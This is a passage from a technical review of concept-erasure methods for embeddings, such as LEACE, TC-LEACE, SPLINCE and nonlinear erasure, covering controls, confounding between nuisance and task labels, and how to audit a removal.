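This control matters because deleting dimensions can change results for reasons unrelated to the nuisance. In the word embeddings that Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested, random deletions accounted for most of an apparent improvement. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), erasing acoustic information from two language models that accept speech lowered their scores at recognizing emotions. Random erasure lowered the scores too, so the drop may only show that the models' handling of emotion is easily disturbed, not that they used acoustic information for the task.

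Removing a single random direction is a weak control. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, such a direction holds on average only a thousandth of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The control rules out the possibility that any small edit helps, but it doesn't show that the direction has to be the one between English and the speakers' first languages. A stronger control would be to remove a direction fitted in the same way for another purpose, such as separating male from female speakers, because it would also carry a lot of variation.

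Deng and colleagues did not remove random directions as a control. Such a control matters little when a method changes nothing, but it would have been useful for the average displacement, δ. Without it, we can't tell whether the changes of 0.003 to 0.01 in AUC came from removing δ or whether any edit of that size would have caused them.

### Frozen and refitted classifiers

One likely reason for the contrast is the difference in how success was measured. The share of clips identified as English depends on which language scores highest for each clip, so a shift common to all the clips can change that share but not AUC. The designs also differ in several other ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences, some better supported than others.

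Kim et al. kept the original classifier, while Wang et al. and Deng et al. trained new ones on the edited embeddings. Removing u eliminates its contribution to the original classifier's scores, and only a newly trained classifier can recover the same information from other coordinates.

Such redundancy does exist in some embeddings. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used logistic regression to find the subspaces of BERT embeddings that hold a person's gender and profession. New classifiers could predict either property as well from its subspace as from the full embedding, but they could also recover much of the same information from the dimensions outside the subspace. If a nuisance were stored twice in this way, a refitted classifier could still detect it after the first copy was removed.

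Removal can still help when classifiers are refitted. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained new classifiers to tell real from synthetic speech and tested them on languages absent from training. They used regression to predict each speech embedding from 256 numbers describing its language, then subtracted the prediction. The equal error rate fell in all 30 combinations of six networks and one to five unseen languages. On average it fell by 9% to 17% of its original value, for instance from 9.83% to 8.19% with four unseen languages.

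Those gains are much smaller than those for accented English, but clearer than any LDA achieved in the instrument experiments. The method also removes far more than one direction. It still failed in some cases. For example, when XLS-R, one of the networks, was trained on a single language and the test language came from the same region, the error rate rose from 3.33% to 4.05%.

A similar experiment on Parkinson's disease produced larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. In *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on patients and healthy speakers of two languages, but only healthy speakers of a third. The classifiers tended to label everyone who spoke the third language as healthy. Their F1 score, which combines the share of patients detected with the share of positive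 diagnoses that are correct, averaged 0.52. Equalizing the mean embeddings of healthy speakers across languages raised it to 0.67, and subtracting the part of each embedding predicted from the language raised it to 0.87.

The test sets contained all the patients who spoke the third language but only a fifth of its healthy speakers. If patients and healthy speakers were equally numerous overall, labelling everyone a patient would give an F1 score of 0.91. The regression may even push classifiers towards labelling everyone a patient. Kim and colleagues fitted it to healthy speakers only, and the best results used no penalty. If half of the 416 speakers were healthy, there would be 208 of them, fewer than the 256 numbers used to predict each embedding. The regression could then fit the embeddings of the healthy training speakers exactly and reduce them to zero, but it would not reduce a new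 healthy speaker's embedding to zero.

The evidence that the method removed information about language is better. A linear classifier's score at identifying a patient's language fell from 0.98 to 0.62, where chance is 0.33, even though the method was fitted without data from patients. Equalizing the means lowered the score only to 0.94.

### Whether the classifier used the direction

Removing a direction can't help a classifier that gives it no weight. The language classifier almost certainly gave weight to u, because u separates English from Hindi, and distinguishing them is part of the classifier's task. The large gains from removing u, compared with none from removing random directions, also suggest this.

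The instrument classifiers may have given almost no weight to the LDA direction. Removing it from YAMNet embeddings left the mean AUC unchanged to two decimal places in all four combinations of training and test dataset. If the classifiers had relied on the direction, at least one of these AUCs would probably have changed.

The way LDA chooses w makes this likely. Take the principal axes of the within-class variation, with variances s₁, s₂ and so on, and call the components of the mean shift along them δ₁, δ₂ and so on. The variance of the embeddings along w is

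(δ₁²/s₁ + δ₂²/s₂ + …) / (δ₁²/s₁² + δ₂²/s₂² + …).

The variance along w is an average of the variances along the axes, and it gives by far the most weight to the smallest ones. Suppose there are two axes, with variances 100 and 0.01, and the shift has a component of 1 along each. The variance along w is then about 0.01. Projecting out w removes only 0.01% of the within-class variance and leaves 71% of the shift's length, nearly all of it along the first axis.

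Losing the second axis would barely affect an instrument classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. The standard deviation along that axis is 0.1, so the classifier would need a weight of 10 to change a typical clip's score by 1, compared with a weight of 0.1 along the first axis. The penalty therefore keeps the second axis's weight close to zero unless that axis is unusually informative about instruments.

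This would account for the overlapping curves that Deng and colleagues saw with LDA. It would also explain why removing the average displacement had some effect, since δ can have a large component along a high-variance axis that the classifier uses. Anyone with the data could test this by computing the variance along w and the trained classifier's weight on it.

### Regularization

Kim and colleagues penalized large weights when they fitted their direction, which may have made it more suitable for removal. As the penalty grows, the weights of a logistic regression shrink toward zero, where the loss falls fastest in the direction of the mean shift δ, so the fitted direction approaches δ. LDA's direction behaves similarly when we add λI to Σ and increase λ. We don't know how close their direction came to δ, because that also depends on the number of clips and the scale of the embeddings.

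Regularization can't explain most of the contrast, though. Deng and colleagues tried δ itself, the limit of infinite regularization, and it changed AUC by at most about one percentage point.

### One axis or many

Accents may also suit a one-dimensional correction better than audio effects do. When Kim and colleagues projected the embeddings onto u, accented English lay between native English and the speakers' first languages, as they had predicted. A single direction also worked for speakers of 14 first languages in Svarah. Accents may also move embeddings in other directions, but the correction only has to remove enough of the movement to bring a clip back across the frozen classifier's decision boundary.

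Audio effects, in contrast, seem to move different clips in different directions, and the best direction for detecting them also depends on the material. Martel and colleagues compared the weights of their reverberation probes for CLAP across datasets. The cosine between the weights was 0.86 for two collections of mixed music, but only 0.46 for speech and isolated notes. For loudness probes, the cosines ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All of these are well above the 0.035 or so expected by chance, so the directions are clearly related.

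Some of this disagreement comes from the datasets rather than the effect, because a probe's weights are a filter and, like w, depend on how the clips in each dataset vary. Comparing the mean shifts would show how much the movement itself differs. Whatever the cause, a filter fitted to speech would be a poor choice for editing mixed music, because the cosine between the speech and mixed-music directions was only 0.31 to 0.34, which puts them at least 70 degrees apart.

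## What useful information is lost, and what nuisance information stays?

Removing the mean shift δ also removes task information if the nuisance and the task label are associated in the data used to fit the edit. Some nuisance information also stays, because equal means constrain only linear predictors over the data as a whole. A nonlinear probe may still detect the transformation, as may a linear probe applied only to cellos.

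### When most of the reverberant clips are cellos

Suppose reverberation adds 1 to the first coordinate of every embedding, and the second coordinate is 1 for cellos and 0 for guitars. If the task is to name the instrument, the second coordinate is enough in any room.

Now suppose that 90% of the reverberant recordings are cellos, compared with 10% of the dry ones. The dry mean is (0, 0.1) and the reverberant mean is (1, 0.9), so δ = (1, 0.8). In general,

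δ = r + (p₁ − p₀)a,

where r is the true effect of reverberation, a is the difference between the average cello and the average guitar, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of cellos in the reverberant and dry groups. Here r = (1, 0), a = (0, 1) and p₁ − p₀ = 0.8.

Mean projection and LEACE both discard δ. In two dimensions, the only information left is the value of x₂ − 0.8x₁.

| Recording | Embedding | x₂ − 0.8x₁ |
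|---|---|---|
| Dry guitar | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Dry cello | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Reverberant guitar | (1, 0) | −0.8 |
| Reverberant cello | (1, 1) | 0.2 |

Before the edit, a classifier that used the second coordinate made no mistakes. After the edit, a classifier refitted on dry recordings would put its threshold at 0.5 and label every reverberant cello recording as guitar.

The remedy is to make p₁ equal to p₀. With 100 recordings in each group, one could keep ten cello and ten guitar recordings from each, but that discards 160 of the 200. Weighting the recordings keeps them all, but each of the ten dry cello recordings then counts nine times as much as a dry guitar recording, which makes the estimate noisier. Both options require instrument labels.

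Pairing doesn't need labels. If the experimenter adds reverberation to all 100 dry clips, cellos make up the same 10% of both groups and δ = (1, 0), so the removal leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Pairing also balances properties that nobody thought to label, such as tempo or key.

### Classifiers that pick up task features

We can't observe how a person's biography would read if they were another gender, so researchers who remove attributes like gender often train a classifier to find them. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that removing what the classifier finds can damage task features, even when the nuisance and the task occupy separate coordinates and the nuisance coordinates alone can perfectly separate the two nuisance classes.

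Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the first coordinate holds the nuisance and the second holds the task. The transformed clips are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the originals are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A classifier that uses only the first coordinate can separate the two groups, with the nearest clips 1 away from the boundary. But if it gives both coordinates equal weight, every clip is 1.41 away, so training selects that classifier instead.

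Projecting out that classifier's direction, (1, 1), replaces the second coordinate with (x₂ − x₁)/2. If a task classifier uses the sign of the second coordinate, two of the four clips are now exactly on its boundary, and its scores depend on the nuisance, which they didn't before.

LDA with a small λ would choose almost the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier. But the mean shift is (4, 0), so mean projection and LEACE would leave the second coordinate unchanged. Both methods are vulnerable to confounding in the means, as in the cello example.

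Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP, which projects out one classifier after another. They tested it on task classifiers trained on examples that all had the same nuisance value, so that the classifiers would not use the nuisance. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unharmed.

Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task label and the nuisance label agreed in three datasets. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance was the presence of negation words such as "never". The other two datasets contained tweets, with the author's gender or race as the nuisance. On MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the frozen classifier to guessing at every level of agreement except 50%, where the labels are unrelated. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

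Stopping removal early can also make a classifier more sensitive to the nuisance. In a synthetic test, the task was to detect number words, the nuisance was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of examples. When accuracy first dropped, after about seven rounds, changing the sentence length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 0.25, whereas it had hardly affected the original classifier.

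These experiments removed up to about 20 directions, so removing one would probably do less damage. But they show that a drop in task performance after a removal doesn't prove the classifier was using the nuisance.

### Leakage through the label and within the label

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of inferring an attribute from an embedding. Its main example uses 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for the condition.

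- **Imputation** uses only the task label. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube.
- **Conditional leakage** is what the embedding reveals beyond the label, for example which of two patients with a pneumothorax has a tube.

The difference between the two percentages is p₁ − p₀ again, which He and colleagues call β. It is about 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the cello example. Ranking patients by diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of (1 + β)/2, or 0.886. An embedding that has no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis can't exceed this AUC.

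### Why both kinds of guardedness can't hold

He et al. prove that if β isn't zero, any edit that equalizes the means both overall and within each task label also destroys the linear task signal.

The argument is short. Take any linear score computed from the edited embeddings, and let its average be g₁ for cellos and g₀ for guitars. Suppose reverberation doesn't change the average within either instrument. The average score is then g₀ + p₁(g₁ − g₀) for the reverberant group and g₀ + p₀(g₁ − g₀) for the dry group. The two differ by

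(p₁ − p₀)(g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Overall guardedness requires this to be zero. If β isn't zero, then g₁ = g₀, so on average the score contains no information about the instrument.

An edit that equalizes the overall means of the reverberant and non-reverberant groups and keeps some task signal must therefore leave a difference between the groups within at least one instrument. In the cello example, reverberation lowers x₂ − 0.8x₁ by 0.8 for both instruments. The overall means are equal only because the reverberant group has more cellos, which have higher values.

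The same difference explains why the edit harms the task. Before the edit, a reverberant cello scored 1 higher than a dry guitar on the second coordinate. Afterward, it scores only 0.2 higher, which is 1 − β times the original gap. Most of the loss is in comparisons like this one, which follow the association in the data.

Stronger erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. He and colleagues also prove that if an edit makes the embeddings fully independent of the attribute, any score that still carries task information must depend on the attribute among examples with the same task label, for at least one label.

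### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose equalizing the means within each task label instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, has four steps:

1. Compute the mean shift separately for each task label, such as one shift for cellos and one for guitars.
2. Whiten the embeddings, as in LEACE.
3. Project out both shifts, which removes at most two directions.
4. Undo the whitening.

Fitting requires both the task label and the attribute for every example, but the result is a single linear edit, so applying it to a new embedding requires neither. In the cello example, both shifts are (1, 0), so TC-LEACE removes the first coordinate and keeps the instrument. The only overall difference left between dry and reverberant recordings comes from their different shares of cellos.

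The table shows results for the radiographs, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest images. All values are AUCs on patients whose images were not used to fit the edit. The last two rows compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
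| Tube, all patients, better of the two kinds of probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, better of the two kinds of probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in tube status. TC-LEACE reduced the loss to 0.042 and hid tube status about as well as LEACE did within each diagnosis.

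Checking for tube information without accounting for diagnosis would lead to the wrong conclusion. TC-LEACE would look worse than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), and LEACE would pass because 0.804 is below the ceiling of 0.886. But after LEACE, a probe can still tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

Within-label leakage also remained after TC-LEACE. Some of it came from sampling error, since only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax. The edit has to estimate a shift in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same embeddings they tested, the linear probe's AUC within the two diagnoses fell to 0.502 and 0.483. A neural network still reached 0.655, since neither method guards against nonlinear probes.

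Another method in the comparison, which subtracts the overall mean difference using each image's known tube status, increased the leakage. This is exactly what oracle LEACE does for two classes. For RAD-DINO, it raised a neural network's AUC for predicting tube status within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944. The overall difference is partly due to diagnosis, and subtracting that part according to tube status adds information about the tube to the embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis.

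### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

Because the radiographs have only one value of β, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the attribute to hide. The strongest association, between smiling and high cheekbones, had a β of 0.68, but most were weak.

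After LEACE, the average AUC for predicting the hidden attribute within task labels was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. By this measure, 91% to 97% of the original leakage above chance remained.

The benefit of TC-LEACE depended on β. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where the absolute value of β averaged 0.23, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the task loss that came from comparing people who differed in the hidden attribute. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement in the linear task probe wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

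With paired audio clips, β is zero, so TC-LEACE would have little advantage over LEACE if reverberation shifted cello and guitar embeddings in the same direction. If it shifted them in different directions, TC-LEACE could remove both shifts, while LEACE would remove only their average.

He et al. derived a formula that uses β and the AUCs of the original embeddings to predict, before any editing, the task loss on these cross-group comparisons. Its average error was about 0.003 for linear probes on CelebA. On the radiographs, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

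### SPLINCE and its price

SPLINCE keeps overall guardedness and tries to protect the task signal in another way. With two task labels, let t be the mean embedding for one label minus the mean for the other, which is proportional to the covariance between the embeddings and the label. SPLINCE requires a matrix P with

Pδ = 0 and Pt = t,

and chooses the one that makes the smallest mean squared change. No such matrix exists if t is a multiple of δ.

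With equal numbers of dry and reverberant recordings, the cello example has t = (0.8, 1). SPLINCE maps every embedding to this vector multiplied by (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.36. The average cello embedding and the average guitar embedding stay the same distance apart.

But SPLINCE can't recover the information lost by removing δ. Although it increases the distance between a dry guitar and a dry cello from 1 to 3.6, a reverberant cello still lies only a fifth of the way from the dry guitar to the dry cello.

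Stretching can help a regularized classifier, which penalizes large weights, because it makes the surviving signal easier to use. Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies in which being a professor and being male went together 90% of the time. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of t, and the orthogonal method kept 0.1%. On test data without the association, a regularized classifier refitted after SPLINCE was more accurate than one refitted after LEACE or the orthogonal method. With all 28 professions, whose link to gender is weaker, the three methods performed about equally well after refitting.

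SPLINCE does not make the smallest possible edit. In the earlier test with Llama 2 7B, LEACE reduced the effect of factual gender on the odds of "he" from a factor of 15.7 to 12.1. SPLINCE raised it to 24.3, and to 78.2 when Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers instead of one. SPLINCE can therefore exaggerate the model's use of factual gender rather than simply preserve it. On a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers.

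SPLINCE also doesn't resolve the conflict that He and colleagues describe. Because it equalizes the overall means and keeps t, it must leave a linear difference within at least one task label if β isn't zero.

### Equal means, unequal variances

Nonlinear information can also remain, so a nonlinear probe can detect a transformation even if the means are equal both overall and within every label.

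Suppose that, after the edit, one coordinate has mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the originals and 3 for the transformed clips. The best weight a logistic regression can give this coordinate is zero. But a clip at 5 or −5 is almost certainly transformed. If both groups are Gaussian and equally common, the best rule labels a clip as transformed when its value is more than 1.57 from zero. It correctly labels 88% of the originals and 60% of the transformed clips, or 74% overall.

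A linear classifier could find nearly the same rule if we also gave it the square of the coordinate, whose mean is 1 for the originals and 9 for the transformed clips. To remove the difference in variance, we would have to equalize that mean too. Differences in shape would then still show up in the means of other functions, such as the fourth power or the product of two coordinates.

On CelebA after LEACE, a new linear probe that wasn't given the task label recovered the hidden attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

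### Nonlinear erasure

Blocking nonlinear probes requires a measure of dependence that detects more than differences in means. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the embedding and functions of the label. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only when the embedding and the label are independent.

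Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of networks that gradually reduce the HSIC between the embedding and the nuisance, while trying to keep the HSIC high with the original embedding and, when available, the task labels. On text embeddings, nonlinear probes still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of the earlier methods. Obliviator brought them close to chance, but task accuracy fell during the erasure.

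The loss of useful information varied with the network and the data. When given task labels, Obliviator removed gender from the embeddings of the large language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B and made professions only slightly harder to predict. The loss was greater for BERT. It also grew when Akbari and colleagues skewed the data so that race and sentiment were associated, the same confounding as in the cello example.

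Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder instead. The encoder maps the embedding x to a new vector z, and the decoder reconstructs x from z and the nuisance label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and the label.

The decoder receives the label, so z doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the label, then z must hold everything else in x. This assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the nuisance, and training on a finite sample may not reach this ideal solution.

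On BERT embeddings of biographies, Simai and colleagues reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and could still predict profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 61% with profession labels and 56% without. Linear classifiers predicted profession with about 79% accuracy on unedited BERT embeddings in the LEACE experiments, so even the better method probably loses a noticeable amount of profession information.

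*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) takes a third approach and derives an edit that guarantees perfect erasure. It assumes that the embeddings take a finite number of values with a known distribution. That distribution may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

These methods are all more complicated than a projection. Obliviator and the autoencoder replace the embedding with the output of a trained network, which generally means training a new classifier instead of using a frozen one. With only a few hundred clips, a trained encoder could also easily overfit.

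### Why a probe at chance on the fitting data proves nothing

A common check is to fit LEACE, train a linear probe on the same edited embeddings, and confirm that it scores at chance. The probe will always score at chance here, because LEACE makes the two class means exactly equal on the fitting data, so the best linear predictor is a constant. This would happen even if the edit were useless on every other clip. In all the experiments by He and colleagues, this probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5.

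On new data, the means differ because the estimate of δ was imperfect. For unpaired groups and a strong shift, He and colleagues estimate the squared length of the remaining difference in whitened coordinates as about

(D − 1)/(nπ₀π₁),

where n is the number of fitting examples and π₀ and π₁ are the proportions of the two groups. With D = 512, n = 2,048 and equal groups, this is almost exactly 1, so the new means are about one standard deviation apart. A probe that knew the right direction would have an AUC of 0.76. A real probe would do worse, because it has to estimate that direction from its own data. With matched clips, the error in δ is usually much smaller, but only new clips can confirm it.

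### How to audit a removal

An audit needs three separate sets of recordings, one to fit the edit, one to train the probes and one to test them. The following checks cover the failures described above.

1. **Train new linear and nonlinear probes** to tell edited originals from edited transformed clips. A linear probe above chance on new clips means that a mean shift remains, as it usually does after projecting out the LDA direction w. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the groups differ in variance or shape.
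2. **Probe within each task label,** such as cellos alone and then guitars alone. Report each result separately, because an average can hide one label where the probe does well. If the nuisance and the label are associated, also compute the ceiling (1 + β)/2, since an overall AUC above it proves that the embedding reveals more than the label does.
3. **Measure task performance at each strength of the transformation,** including zero. Use both the frozen classifier and a refitted one, and report accuracy at a fixed threshold as well as AUC.
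4. **Edit the input of a classifier that doesn't use the nuisance.** Following Kumar and colleagues, one can train it on clips that all have the same nuisance value. If its performance drops, the edit is removing task information.
5. **Repeat the task tests with no edit and with random directions removed.**

The third check matters because errors at different strengths can cancel in an average. In the earlier curved-path example, weak reverberation did not affect the second coordinate before the edit. After δ was removed, weak reverberation moved that coordinate by −1.6 and strong reverberation moved it by +1.6. The average change is zero, but a frozen classifier that uses this coordinate would be wrong in opposite directions at the two strengths.

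If the nuisance and the task label are associated, overall task accuracy can also be misleading, since a classifier can score well by relying on the nuisance. Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the association, such as dry cellos and reverberant guitars, and dividing it by the accuracy, on the same examples, of a classifier trained without access to the association. The further this ratio is from 1, the more the classifier probably depends on the nuisance.

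### Detectable but harmless

A probe that detects the nuisance doesn't show that the nuisance will hurt task performance. For example, if reverberation adds 10 to a coordinate that the instrument classifier gives no weight, a probe could detect reverberation in every clip even though no instrument score would change.

With matched clips, we can test directly whether the task classifier relies on the nuisance by comparing its scores on the original and transformed versions of each clip. Kumar and colleagues did the equivalent with synthetic sentences, changing the length while keeping the number words. For someone who only wants a robust classifier, this comparison is more informative than any probe, and if the scores barely change, there may be no reason to edit the embeddings.

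The hospital example was meant to protect privacy, so the probe results matter whether or not the pneumothorax classifier uses the chest tube information. A recipient who can tell which patients had a chest tube has learned something about their treatment.

A harmless nuisance can also become harmful if someone trains a new classifier on the same embeddings. If most of the cellos in the new training set are reverberant, the new classifier may learn to use the coordinate that the old classifier did not.
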